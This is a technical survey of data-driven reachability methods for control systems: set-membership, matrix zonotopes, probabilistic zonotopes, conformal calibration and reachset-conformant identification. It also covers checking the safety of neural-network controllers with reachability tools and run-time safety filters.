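Reachset-conformant identification needs a nominal model, a generator template and several hundred recorded brake applications, which are expensive to collect. Other methods compute reachable sets from recordings under different assumptions. Set-membership methods can work with very few recordings, but the engineer must supply a noise bound in advance. Conformal methods need no noise bound and work with almost any model, but they require setting aside part of the recordings for calibration.

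### Keeping every model that fits the data

Set-membership identification doesn't pick a single nominal model. It keeps every model that could have produced the recordings under the given noise bound. Take a system with one state,

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + w_k,$$

where the engineer doesn't know a (its true value is 0.8) but knows that the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1 in either direction. The recordings contain two transitions, from 1 to 0.9 and from 2 to 1.7. The first is possible only if a lies between 0.8 and 1, and the second only if a lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The consistent values are therefore those from 0.8 to 0.9.

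Matrix-zonotope reachability replaces this exact set with a larger one that is easier to compute. A matrix zonotope is a zonotope whose center and generators are matrices. Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control*, give the formulas for linear systems $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$ with measured states. The matrices $X_-$ and $U_-$ contain the states and inputs before each recorded transition, and $X_+$ contains the states after it. Without measurement noise, the set of models is

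$$\mathcal{M}_\Sigma = (X_+ - \mathcal{M}_w)\begin{bmatrix} X_- \\ U_- \end{bmatrix}^{\dagger},$$

where $\mathcal{M}_w$ contains every sequence of disturbances within the bound and † denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves a least-squares problem. This set contains every pair of matrices A and B that is consistent with the data. The reachable sets then follow from

$$\mathcal{R}_{k+1} = \mathcal{M}_\Sigma\,(\mathcal{R}_k \times \mathcal{U}_k) \oplus \mathcal{W},$$

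where $\mathcal{U}_k$ is the set of possible inputs and $\mathcal{W}$ the set of possible disturbances.

In the example, the formula gives values of a from 0.80 to 0.92, centered on the least-squares estimate of 0.86. The value 0.92 is inconsistent with the data, because the second transition would then need a disturbance of −0.14, which is outside the noise bound. The formula includes 0.92 because it varies the two disturbances independently, without requiring that a single a fit both transitions. If the engineer records 100 more transitions from each of the two states, the interval doesn't narrow. Its half-width is the noise bound times $\sum|x_k| / \sum x_k^2$, and both sums grow by the same factor.

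If the noise bound is correct, these sets are certain to contain every possible state, even far from the recordings. From x = 10, the example system moves to between 7.9 and 8.1, and the matrix-zonotope method predicts 7.9 to 9.3. A reachset-conformant model with a nominal a of 0.86 and an additive disturbance needs a disturbance of only 0.04 to explain the two transitions, so it predicts 8.56 to 8.64, which includes none of the possible next states. Its coverage guarantee does not apply here because none of the recordings started near 10.

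### When the noise bound is wrong

Suppose the engineer believes the disturbance never exceeds 0.05. The first transition then allows values of a from 0.85 to 0.95, and the second from 0.825 to 0.875. The ranges overlap, so nothing looks wrong, but neither contains the true value of 0.8. The matrix-zonotope formula gives a range for a of 0.83 to 0.89. From x = 10, it predicts a state between 8.25 and 8.95, which again misses every possible outcome.

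Sometimes the data prove that the bound is too small. If the second disturbance had been −0.1, the system would have moved from 2 to 1.5, and the second range would have been 0.725 to 0.775, which doesn't overlap with the first. Researchers ran into this kind of contradiction in the robot-arm studies where they had to raise their bounds by hand (see the section on the linear program). The matrix-zonotope formula never intersects the ranges, so it doesn't detect such contradictions.

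A very cautious bound avoids the problem but can make the result useless. With a bound of 0.3, the formula gives values of a from 0.68 to 1.04, so the engineer can't tell whether the state shrinks or grows. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, 2026) point out that engineers usually choose the bound from data or by judgement. For Gaussian noise, no finite bound is correct.

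Handling measurement noise or nonlinear dynamics requires more prior knowledge. For measurement noise v, Selim and colleagues also assume a bound on Av, although A is unknown. The nonlinear version needs both a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the dynamics can change, and the largest distance from any relevant point to the nearest recorded one.

### Separating past disturbances from future ones

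The matrix-zonotope method uses the noise bound to determine which models are consistent with the data, and adds it again at every predicted step. In *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes*, Modares, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat these two uses separately. The recorded disturbances have already happened, so each has a fixed value that data can narrow down, but future disturbances remain random however much data the engineer records.

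In the example with the correct bound of 0.1, a lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The first recorded disturbance was 0.9 − a, so it was between 0 and 0.1, but the next disturbance can still be −0.1.

Modares and colleagues start from a cautious description of the disturbance as a *probabilistic zonotope*,

$$w = c + G_d\,\lambda + G_s\,\nu, \qquad -1 \le \lambda_i \le 1, \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

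which adds Gaussian noise to an ordinary zonotope. For every recorded transition, they compute which disturbances are possible given their prior knowledge of A and B. They also require a single model to explain all transitions, which the matrix-zonotope formula above doesn't. In the example, this requirement removes the values of a between 0.90 and 0.92. The narrower disturbance sets then give a smaller set of models.

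A linear program also shrinks the description of future disturbances to the smallest shifted and scaled copy of the original disturbance set that contains all of these sets. Suppose the original bound is 0.3 and the engineer knows that a lies between 0.75 and 0.85. Then one recorded disturbance was between 0.05 and 0.15 and the other was between 0 and 0.2, so the program returns the range from 0 to 0.2. This range excludes negative disturbances, which do occur.

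Two transitions are too few to justify the smaller set, so the method keeps the original set until it has enough transitions to satisfy a scenario bound. For a disturbance with one component, a coverage of 0.95 with a confidence of 0.95 requires 93 transitions if the sets for different transitions are independent. But the sets come from the same trajectory and depend on the same unknown model, so the real confidence may be lower.

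The guarantee also weakens as the horizon grows. In the basic version without refinement, the set of models and each step's disturbance set are each valid with a chosen probability, and these probabilities multiply. If each is 0.99, the reachable sets for ten steps are valid with probability at least $0.99^{11}$, about 0.90.

### Split conformal prediction for trajectories

Split conformal prediction, introduced in the section on coverage, needs no noise bound. The engineer fits a model to training trajectories, scores separate calibration trajectories, and uses a quantile of those scores as the threshold. A trajectory has an error at every step, so the score has to combine these errors into one number. Huang and colleagues divide each error by the typical error at that step and use the largest ratio as the score.

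Suppose the typical errors of a cart model are 0.05 m, 0.1 m and 0.2 m at steps 1 to 3, and a calibration trajectory has errors of 0.1 m, 0.3 m and 0.2 m. The ratios of its errors to the typical errors are 2, 3 and 1, and its score is the largest ratio, 3. If the threshold is 2.5, the predicted sets extend 0.125 m, 0.25 m and 0.5 m to either side of the prediction, and this trajectory is outside its set only at step 2. Since each trajectory has one score, the guarantee covers all steps at once, and a longer horizon doesn't require more calibration trajectories.

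With 100 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%, the standard rule takes the fifth-largest score. Coverage is then at least 95% on average over possible calibration sets, but Huang and colleagues calculate that any one calibration set has a 43.6% chance of giving less than 95%. They therefore take the second-largest score, which reduces this chance to 3.7%. The "PAC" (probably approximately correct) in their title refers to this kind of guarantee, which specifies both a coverage level and the confidence that it is met.

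A coverage of 0.95 with a confidence of 0.95 takes at least 59 calibration trajectories, not counting the training trajectories. The scenario bound also gives 59 for one scaling factor, and 181 for five.

### Conformalized data-driven reachability

Huang and colleagues turn this calibration into a reachability method for linear systems in five steps:

1. Fit A and B to the training trajectories by least squares.
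2. Predict every trajectory from its measured initial state and recorded inputs, without correcting the prediction along the way.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the prediction error over the training trajectories, for each state variable and time step.
4. Score each calibration trajectory by its largest error in units of these standard deviations, and choose the threshold $\hat q$.
5. Propagate the set of initial states and the sets of inputs through the fitted model. At each step k, add a box whose half-widths are $\hat q$ times the standard deviations.

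The method was tested on a simulated system with five state variables over five time steps, using 100 trajectories for training and 100 for calibration. The matrix-zonotope method, run for comparison, used all 200 trajectories and the true noise bound. Its sets had 2.6 times the volume of the first method's sets when the noise had the same value in all five components. When the noise components were independent, its sets had 47 million times the volume, or about 34 times the width per dimension.

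Part of this difference arises because the matrix-zonotope sets are guaranteed to cover every noise sequence within the bound, while the conformal sets need to cover only 95% of trajectories. The rest comes from multiplying the current set by a set of models at every step. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the matrix-zonotope volume by only 1.3% for the first kind of noise and 16% for the second, which is consistent with the half-width formula.

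Huang and colleagues also changed the initial states and the controller after calibration. They compared their method with two others that calibrate on the states instead of the prediction error. One measures how far each state lies outside the propagated sets from step 5, and the other fits a box around the average training state. The table gives the percentage of trajectories that stayed inside the sets at every step, with a target of 95%.

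| Test conditions | Prediction error | Distance to propagated set | Box around average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Initial states at the corners of their set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner start and constant extreme input | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

During calibration, the inputs were random and partly cancelled out, so the states stayed near the middle of the propagated sets. Under a constant extreme input, they stay near the edge, where a little noise is enough to push them out. The prediction error doesn't have this problem, because it splits into

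$$e_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^{k-1-i}\, w_i \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^{k-1-i}\,\Delta M \begin{bmatrix} \hat x_i \\ u_i \end{bmatrix},$$

where ΔM is the error in the fitted matrices. The first sum depends only on the noise, so a new controller can affect the error only through the second.

If the second sum can change a score by at most ρ, a threshold of $\hat q + 2\rho$ gives a valid guarantee for every controller that respects the input limits. The factor of 2 is needed because the model error may have lowered the calibration scores by ρ and may raise the new score by ρ. Huang and colleagues cannot yet obtain ρ from data, so they have shown coverage under new controllers only in experiments. Their final sets also had about six times the volume of the other two and covered almost 100% of trajectories, when 95% would have been enough.

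### Nonlinear and neural models

For nonlinear systems, Huang and colleagues fit a separate affine model (a linear model plus a constant) for each time step. They tested this on a system with a square-root term, whose slope is infinite at zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists and the nonlinear matrix-zonotope method doesn't apply. The reachable sets contained 99.96% of the test trajectories. The guarantee for the original conditions also holds for nonlinear systems, but the argument about new controllers doesn't, because it depends on the noise having the same effect in every state.

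A neural network can also supply the predictions. Huang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hashemi and colleagues that uses conformal inference to compute reachable sets from learned models. For a single plan with a known initial state, the engineer only has to run the network once and add the calibrated box at each step. This requires no derivatives and no bound on the linearization error, so ReLU and steep activation functions cause no difficulties. A large set of initial states is harder to handle because the engineer needs a way to propagate sets through the network.

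A box ignores how errors in different outputs depend on one another. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* lists several remedies, with examples as recent as 2025. They include copulas (functions that describe the dependence between variables) for time series, and generative neural networks that produce nonconvex prediction sets. These methods often need large data sets or assumptions about the form of the uncertainty.

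### ConfID against data splitting

Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two methods that use the same nominal model but reserve some test cases for calibration. The *data-splitting variant* solves ConfID's linear program on most of the test cases, then multiplies all scaling factors by a common number calibrated on the rest. The *residual box* puts an axis-aligned box around the prediction errors and calibrates its size in the same way. For a single known plan, this box is close to what Huang and colleagues' method would produce.

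The experiments applied all three methods to the pendulum, the planar quadrotor and the recordings of a KUKA industrial robot. Each method received 200 test cases. The experiment was repeated with 50 random draws, and every model was tested on 100 new test cases.

Average coverage differed little between methods on the pendulum and the robot. For reachset conformance, the ConfID models enclosed 99% of new test cases for the pendulum, compared with 97% for the data-splitting variant and 98% for the residual box. For the robot, the figures were 98%, 97% and 96%. The gap was larger for the quadrotor, where ConfID's trace-conformant models reproduced 97% of new output sequences and the residual box reproduced 91%. Every method's coverage was at most about one percentage point below the expected coverage that the theory guarantees for ConfID.

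The data-splitting variant's sets were on average as large as ConfID's. The residual box's sets were larger for trace conformance, by 30% per dimension for the quadrotor (see the section on the interval norm). The three methods were closer for simulation conformance. On the quadrotor, they covered 98%, 98% and 97% of new test cases, and the box's sets were only about 5% larger per dimension than ConfID's.

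The methods differed mainly in how much coverage varied from draw to draw. For the quadrotor's reachset program, the theory guarantees at least 90% coverage with confidence 0.86 for ConfID and 0.72 for the data-splitting variant and the residual box. In the experiment, ConfID reached 90% coverage in all 50 draws, while the data-splitting variant fell short in up to 12 draws and the residual box in up to 16.

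These results depend on how Lützow and colleagues split the data. They reserved the fewest calibration cases that give the same expected coverage as ConfID. For the quadrotor, this is only 12 of the 200 cases, so the confidence in 90% coverage is $1 - 0.9^{12} = 0.72$. With 100 calibration cases, an engineer could ignore the six largest scores and still have 90% coverage with a confidence of 0.88. Expected coverage would be at least 0.93, compared with 0.92 for ConfID. However, the linear program would have only the other 100 cases to determine the shape of the sets. This could make the sets larger, and the experiment doesn't show by how much.

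Lützow and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each tested their own method. Lützow and colleagues excluded most published alternatives as not comparable, because these replace the nominal model with a different kind of model, depend on a particular reachability algorithm, or only test uncertainty sets that the user has chosen. Huang and colleagues didn't include reachset-conformant identification in their comparison either, so neither study compares the two groups' methods directly.

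### Choosing a method

| Method | What the engineer must supply | Output | Guarantee | Data needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset-conformant identification | Nominal model and generator template | A model with uncertainty sets | Coverage with a stated confidence, for test cases from the same source | Measured outputs; many more test cases than scaling factors |
| Set membership and matrix zonotopes | A correct noise bound and a linear model structure, or a Lipschitz constant | A set of models and their reachable sets | Certain containment for all admitted initial states and inputs | Measured states; at least as many transitions as states and inputs combined |
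| Probabilistic zonotopes | Cautious prior sets for the disturbance and the linear model | A set of models, a disturbance set and reachable sets | Containment with high probability, which decreases with the horizon | Measured states; enough transitions to shrink the disturbance set |
| Conformalized data-driven reachability | Sets of initial states and inputs | Reachable sets up to the recorded horizon | Coverage with a stated confidence, for trajectories from the same source | Measured states; training trajectories plus at least 59 for calibration (95% coverage, 95% confidence) |

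Matrix zonotopes are the better choice when the engineer has a trustworthy noise bound, the system is close to linear, and the plans to check differ from the recorded ones. Reachset-conformant identification and conformal calibration need further assumptions to guarantee anything for such plans, and probabilistic zonotopes cover them only with high probability. If the only available bound is very cautious but recordings keep arriving during operation, this method can also tighten the bound.

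Conformal calibration is preferable when the predictor is a large neural network that is hard to linearize, or when a realistic template would need dozens of scaling factors. It also suits data with occasional outliers, because a rule fixed in advance can set the threshold below the largest scores. Its sets are sufficient if the safety check's time horizon is no longer than the recordings.

Reachset-conformant identification makes more sense when test cases are expensive and a few scaling factors describe the uncertainty well. It also works when sensors measure only some of the states. An engineer can connect the model it returns to models of other components or use that model to design a controller, which a list of calibrated sets doesn't allow.

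## Checking the safety of learned controllers

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into commands. A training algorithm sets its parameters, so even its designers often can't explain why it gives a particular command. Engineers therefore mostly judge such controllers by running them.

Test runs can support a safety guarantee without a conformant model. If 459 independent runs end without a collision, an engineer can claim with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of such runs collide, because a controller with a higher collision rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing all 459 without one. This takes less data than identifying a conformant model, which with five scaling factors requires 1,160 test cases for a coverage of 0.99 at the same confidence. But the claim concerns only the average over all runs of the kind tested, so it can't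 be used to check whether a particular lane change could end in a collision.

A verification algorithm can prove that the controller never steers a model into the unsafe set, whatever disturbances occur within given bounds. However, the real system may exceed those bounds. For example, the plan of nine commands passes the check on the cart model with a slip of at most 0.05 m per step, but the worn cart slips more than the model allows and hits the wall. Reachset-conformant identification reduces this mismatch between model and system by taking the bounds from recordings and limiting how often a new run may fall outside the model's predictions.

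### Passed and failed checks

Suppose the scalar system from the section on the linear program describes a cart under a learned controller. The state is the cart's distance from its target in metres, and the controller halves this distance at every step, apart from a disturbance of up to 0.2 m. The sensor adds noise of up to 0.1 m. If the cart starts at 1 m, the nominal model predicts 0.25 m at step 2, and the half-width of the reachable set is 0.4 m. The output at step 2 therefore lies in [−0.15, 0.65], where a negative value means the cart has overshot its target.

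The lowest output in the reachable set is −0.15. If outputs below −0.2 are unsafe, the set contains no unsafe outputs and the check passes. If outputs below −0.1 are unsafe, the set contains unsafe outputs between −0.15 and −0.1, so the check fails.

The output reaches −0.15 only if the disturbance at both steps and the noise all take their largest possible values in the same direction. The real cart may never produce this combination, so the failed check doesn't show that it will overshoot that far. The engineer can reject the plan, look for a less conservative model, or test the plan directly.

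The passed check is also limited because the set encloses sensor readings rather than true positions. A reading of −0.15 is inside the set, but it can come from a cart at −0.25, which would have hit a wall at −0.2. To protect the true position, the engineer has to extend the unsafe region's boundary by the sensor error, from −0.2 to −0.1, and the plan then fails the check.

### The risk that remains after a passed check

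Call a test case *certified* if the model's reachable sets contain no unsafe output at any step. If a certified test case produces an unsafe output anyway, that output must lie outside the model's reachable set. Every such accident is therefore also a coverage miss. If the coverage is c, this gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{certified and unsafe}) \le 1 - c, \qquad \mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{certified}) \le \frac{1-c}{\mathbb{P}(\text{certified})}.$$

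With a coverage of 0.99, the risk among certified cases is at most 2% if half of all cases pass the check, and at most 10% if one in ten passes. If only one in a hundred passes, the bound is an uninformative 100%. An engineer can estimate the share of certified cases by applying the check to plans drawn from the expected mix, without running the system.

The risk can be this high because the check is more likely to pass plans with small reachable sets, including those whose sets are wrongly small. Suppose one plan in a hundred crosses ice, and the model does not account for ice, so its reachable sets fail to contain any of these runs. Its coverage is still 0.99. If heavy traffic makes the check reject 90 of the other 99 plans but none of the icy ones, one in ten certified plans crosses ice, and all of those may crash.

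In most applications the risk of harm will be lower than the miss rate, since many misses are harmless. For example, a car that leaves its predicted set by a centimetre on an empty road hits nothing. But coverage alone doesn't show how many misses are harmless.

A coverage of 0.99 is also modest for a system in daily use. Over 10,000 runs, it allows up to 100 certified runs on average to end in the unsafe set. Reducing this to one requires a coverage of 0.9999, and with five scaling factors, reaching that expected coverage takes 49,999 test cases. Counting accidents directly also takes a lot of data, since claiming the same rate with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 certified runs without an accident.

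### Putting the network in the loop

If the engineer has a model of the system without its controller, and also has the controller's network, an algorithm can compute the reachable sets of the two together:

1. Start with the set of possible states.
2. Add the sensor noise to get the set of possible measurements.
3. Enclose the network's command between linear functions of the measurement.
4. Insert these bounds into the model and add the disturbance set, which gives the possible states at the next step.
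5. Compare the outputs with the unsafe set, and repeat from step 2.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third step. For example, a cart starts within 1 m of its target and moves by exactly the commanded distance, so $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$. Its controller is a single-neuron network, $u_k = -\tanh(x_k)$, and its sensor is perfect. For positions between −1 and 1, tanh(x) differs from 0.8x by at most 0.063. The next position is therefore within 0.063 of 0.2x, so the cart ends up within 0.263 m of the target. The exact bound is 0.238 m.

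An algorithm that passes on only the range of commands, from −0.76 m to 0.76 m, produces a much larger reachable set. It loses the link between position and command, so the set must include the case where a cart at 1 m moves another 0.76 m away. The half-width is therefore 1.76 m, although the controller brings the cart closer to its target from every position except the target itself. Repeating the calculation makes the set grow further, as in the feedback loop in the section on combining models.

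*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that keeps this link. It bounds the network with CROWN, an algorithm that works backwards through the layers to find linear upper and lower bounds on the output. DiffReach gives both bounds the same slope, so the command becomes a linear function plus an interval, as in the cart example. For the motion between two commands, it uses Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. The model of the system can also be a neural network.

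The fourth step inserts the controller into the model's equations. As in the section on combining models, this is safe if the model is trace conformant, but reachset conformance alone is not enough. A trace-conformant model can reproduce the measurements of a real run, so the network issues the same commands as in that run.

Shen and Chou chose the perturbation sizes in their experiments themselves, and they write that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics. To account for model error, they suggest enlarging the sets by calibrated bounds, for example from conformal prediction. Trace-conformant identification could also supply such bounds, as sets for the disturbance and the noise.

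### Size and horizon

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, still described the verification of neural controllers as hard to scale to many state variables and to long horizons. DiffReach has since made progress mainly on the number of variables. Shen and Chou tested it on two large simulated systems, a swarm of quadrotors and a robot arm, over 100 time steps (two seconds for the swarm and one second for the arm). They compared the computed sets with the spread of 100,000 simulated runs.

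| System | State variables | Width relative to simulated runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 1.37 on average over the positions | 0.20 s |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 1.75 and 1.96 for the two coordinates of its tip | 0.05 s |
| Ten-joint arm, initial set split into 512 parts | 40 | 1.53 and 1.44 | 0.39 s |

Simulated runs can only underestimate the true reachable set, so the computed sets are somewhat tighter than these ratios suggest. Splitting helps because linear bounds are more accurate on smaller sets. Each part is a separate calculation, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

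Computed reachable sets can become much too large over long horizons. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the volume of the computed set was typically 1.9 times that of the simulated runs at the original horizon, and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. The computed set became infinitely large in 42% of cases, which Shen and Chou left out of the ratios. Splitting the initial set into eight parts lowered the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%. A safety check over such a horizon would therefore often fail even if the controller flies well.

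One remedy is to train networks that are easier to verify. Shen and Chou add the size of the reachable sets to the training loss, so training favours networks that don't amplify uncertainty. On 1,000 random initial sets, these networks predicted or tracked slightly less accurately than networks trained in the usual way, but their reachable sets were much smaller.

Shen and Chou also used the sets for planning. Their planner simulates many candidate command sequences and penalizes those whose reachable sets are large or overlap the unsafe set. Under large disturbances, it completed its tasks more often than a planner that used conventionally trained networks and no reachable sets. It ran about ten times per second on a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, but Shen and Chou report no success rates for this trial. The planner penalizes overlap with the unsafe set but doesn't forbid it, so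 the plan it selects still has to pass a separate safety check.

Xu and colleagues also use reachable sets for training, but compute them backwards from the target. For each step, they find a set of states from which some permitted command leads into the next set, whatever the disturbance. They then train the network to steer towards the center of the next set. A safe command exists for every state in these sets, but the network may not output it, so they test the trained network with conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee. Computing the sets assumes that the disturbance set is known, but in practice engineers have to estimate it from data.

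### Matching the verification algorithm to the identification

A safety check must compute reachable sets with the same algorithm as the identification or a more conservative one (see the first section). For the same uncertainty bounds, the safety check's sets must contain those from the identification for every test case and time step.

For the system $x_{k+1} = -0.5\,x_k + w_k$, suppose the measured deviation at step 2 is 0.75. If the disturbance can change from step to step, a bound of 0.5 is enough to account for the measurement, because the two disturbances can add up to 1.5 times the bound. If verification then uses a constant disturbance, the two effects partly cancel, the predicted half-width is only 0.25, and the reachable set excludes the measurement used to identify the bound. Identifying the bound with a constant disturbance and verifying with a changing one is safe. The bound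 is then 1.5 and the half-width is 2.25, which is conservative but contains the measurement.

The safe order is common in robotics. Liu and colleagues prove that holding the disturbance constant within each sampling period gives a subset of what a continuously changing disturbance can produce. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, use this smaller set for identification. For long recordings, they also propose holding the disturbance constant for as long as a robot touches a surface, which leaves fewer constraints in the linear program.

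An algorithm's settings matter as well as the choice of algorithm, because a shorter time step or a higher limit on the number of generators can make the computed sets smaller. With neural networks, the mismatch can be large. For example, the neural-network model of the hydraulic brake unit encloses its recordings only when linearized (see the section on combining models). A tool such as DiffReach bounds the network itself, so its sets could exclude the recorded pressures. With ConfID's error compensation, any algorithm that returns a superset of the nonlinear model's exact reachable set is acceptable.

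### A safety filter at run time

An engineer may not be able to verify a controller for every situation in advance. A *safety filter* checks each command just before the system carries it out and changes the command if necessary. The filter doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the controller can be a network of any size.

The filter relies on a simple backup controller and a *safe set*, which contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the cart, the backup is to stop. If we assume a stopped cart doesn't slip, every position short of the wall at 9.5 m belongs to the safe set.

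Suppose the cart is at 7.6 m and the filter has already approved a command of 1 m. With a slip of up to 0.1 m, the next position will be between 8.5 m and 8.7 m. The learned controller then commands another move of 1 m, which could take the cart to 9.8 m. The filter shortens this command to just under 0.7 m, the largest move after which the cart can still stop before the wall.

Gruber and Althoff, in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set*, build such a filter from recorded data. Before operation, they fit a linear model and a box of disturbances to the recorded transitions, choosing both together so that the box is as small as possible. From this model they compute the backup controller and a large safe set. At every time step k, the filter then works as follows:

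1. It measures the state, applies the command approved earlier, and receives the command that the learned controller wants to use at step k + 1.
2. While the current command is running, it searches for the permitted command closest to the desired one that keeps every predicted state at step k + 2 inside the safe set.
3. If it finds one, it applies that command at step k + 1.
4. If no such command exists, or the search takes longer than one time step, the backup controller takes over at step k + 1.

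The backup controller is always available because the filter passes only commands that lead into the safe set. Checking one step ahead makes the filter more conservative. If the cart in the example turns out to be at 8.6 m, a move of almost 0.8 m would have been safe, but the filter had to check the command before that position was measured.

The safety guarantee holds only while the real disturbances stay inside the box. If the filter assumes a slip of at most 0.05 m, it allows a move of almost 0.8 m in the same situation, and a worn cart starting from 8.7 m could reach almost 9.6 m. The filter therefore compares every new measurement with the model. When a disturbance falls outside the box, the filter extends the box just far enough to include it and recomputes the safe set and the backup controller. Until the recomputation finishes, it uses the old backup controller without a guarantee.

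Gruber and Althoff tested the filter on four simulated systems. The desired commands were random for three systems and a combination of sine waves for the fourth; none came from a trained network. For an unstable system with three state variables, they identified the model from 100 transitions and ran the filter for 100,000 steps. The true disturbances went up to 0.04 in each direction, and the identified bounds initially lay between 0.036 and 0.040. The filter had to update its model 38 times, mostly early in the run.

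A simple calculation gives almost the same number. Each of the box's six bounds is the most extreme disturbance so far in its direction. After n transitions, the probability that the next disturbance exceeds a given bound is about 1/(n + 1). Adding these probabilities for all six bounds gives 41 expected updates over 100,000 steps and another 14 over the following 900,000. Updates become rarer but never stop, and each one begins only after a disturbance has exceeded one of the bounds.

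The time each update takes therefore matters. All four systems had a time step of 100 ms. An update took 57 ms on average for the three-variable system, 145 ms for a nonlinear quadrotor model with six state variables, and 1.01 s for a linear quadrotor model with twelve. The largest system thus flies for about ten steps without a guarantee during each update, although Gruber and Althoff describe the updates as fast enough for real time. To reach this speed, each update only rescales the original safe set. The full computation took 40 minutes for the largest system.

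A larger box would need fewer updates. Gruber and Althoff note that people commonly multiply the estimated disturbance set by a safety factor, but object that nobody has a good way to choose the factor. When the smallest box was chosen in a test with two state variables, the volume of the identified set approached the true volume from below as the data increased, so the model was slightly too optimistic with any finite number of recordings.

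### Treating the controlled system as a single black box

The engineer can also leave the controller inside the target system and identify the two together. A test case then consists of an initial state, the trajectory that the controller is supposed to follow, and the measured outputs. The method does not use the network's weights, so it also works when a supplier keeps the controller secret or when the network is too large for a verification tool.

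The resulting sets can be much smaller than those of a model without the controller, because feedback corrects errors as they occur. If a cart carries out planned commands without feedback, slips of up to 0.1 m per step can add up to 0.9 m after nine steps. If a controller also halves the existing error at every step, the error never exceeds 0.2 m. A model identified from recordings of the controlled cart includes this correction automatically.

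In 2022, Roehm and colleagues used recordings of this kind from a real car, a Volkswagen Passat that drove itself along planned trajectories at 10 m/s. It performed a single lane change, a double lane change, a faster double lane change and a slalom, five times each, over about 3 km in total. The model combined equations for the car with those of its hand-designed tracking controller, so it wasn't a black box. Bayesian optimization then found bounds on three errors, two in position and one in heading.

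The reachable sets were at most 0.22 m wide across the road and 0.47 m wide along it, which Roehm and colleagues considered narrow enough for all their intended driving tasks. If the uncertainty across the road exceeded 0.5 m, the model might place the car in the next lane, and the check would reject safe plans. Roehm and colleagues fitted the bounds to the same 20 runs that the sets enclose, and they recommend collecting more data before relying on such a model. Even if the scenario bound applied to this procedure, three bounds and 20 runs would guarantee an expected coverage of only 1 − 3/21, or 0.86.

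Tang and Althoff extended the approach to robots that touch their surroundings. Such a robot follows different equations before and after contact, so their model switches between two linear systems. The model includes the controller, which makes the arm yield to a force as a spring with a damper would. They identified the model from ten runs in which a three-joint robot hit a wooden board, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. The model enclosed every measurement from 15 further runs at three speeds between those two.

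The earlier model failed for impacts at 0.25 m/s, which were hard enough to tilt the robot's mounting. Tang and Althoff then added one run at this speed to the identification data. The new model enclosed all five runs at 0.25 m/s and another five at 0.225 m/s, but the bound on the error in the measured contact force rose from 154 N to 240 N. The larger bound makes it much harder to pass a check that the force stays below 300 N, the example limit in their study.

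Adding a single run from a second, larger robot to the data was almost enough to cover that robot too, with only a few of its position readings falling outside the reachable set, by less than 0.2 mm. These results suggest that a little data from a new condition can improve coverage considerably, but one run doesn't guarantee anything about further runs under that condition, for the reason given in the section on coverage.

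### When the controller changes

Retraining the controller invalidates a black-box model. Suppose the new version removes only a fifth of the cart's error at each step instead of half. The error can then reach 0.43 m after nine steps, while the old model still predicts at most 0.2 m. The engineer has to record data with the new controller and identify the model again.

When the controller changes, a model of the system without its controller remains usable, but its coverage bound may no longer hold. The bound assumes that new test cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but a new controller issues different commands and takes the system to different states. For example, a controller that has learned to drive faster may reach speeds at which the tyres behave differently from anything in the recordings.

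If the new controller only changes how often known situations occur, the loss of coverage is limited. When no kind of test case becomes more than r times as frequent as before, a miss becomes at most r times as likely, so coverage falls from c to no less than 1 − r(1 − c). For example, if fast driving made up 10% of the recordings and makes up 50% of the new controller's runs, r is 5, and a coverage of 0.99 can fall to 0.95. This assumes that fast runs under the new controller resemble the recorded ones. For a situation missing from the recordings, there is no finite r and the bound guarantees nothing. An engineer who expects to retrain the controller should therefore record a wide variety of commands, even ones the present controller rarely uses.

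Training a controller to pass the safety check makes the problem worse. The training algorithm favours behaviour with small predicted sets, and some of these sets are small only because the model is wrong about that behaviour. The new test cases then depend on the model, and therefore on the identification data, so they are no longer exchangeable with those data. This concern applies to Shen and Chou's training method if an engineer uses it with a model identified from earlier recordings.

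In 2021, Liu and colleagues dealt with the problem by running the robot again after each optimization and adding any recordings that the old sets didn't contain (see the section on the interval norm). They applied this to controllers for a robot arm and to an observer that estimates its joint velocities. The guarantees covered the tracking error, the estimation error and whether the commands stay within the robot's limits. Their controllers were linear and had few parameters. A neural network's behaviour can change much more between rounds, so the recordings from one round may be less informative about the next.

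Repeated recording is impractical in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trying out actions and changes after every few trials. Selim and colleagues, whose matrix-zonotope formulas appear in the previous section, therefore use sets that don't depend on which controller produced the data. Their safety layer computes the reachable set for each action the learning controller proposes. If the set overlaps an obstacle, the layer replaces the action with the closest safe one and penalizes the controller. Selim and colleagues tested the layer in simulation on a wheeled robot and a quadrotor. The sets remain valid as the controller explores because they hold for every permitted input, provided the noise bound is correct. They are also wider than sets fitted to one controller's behaviour, so the layer may replace many safe actions.

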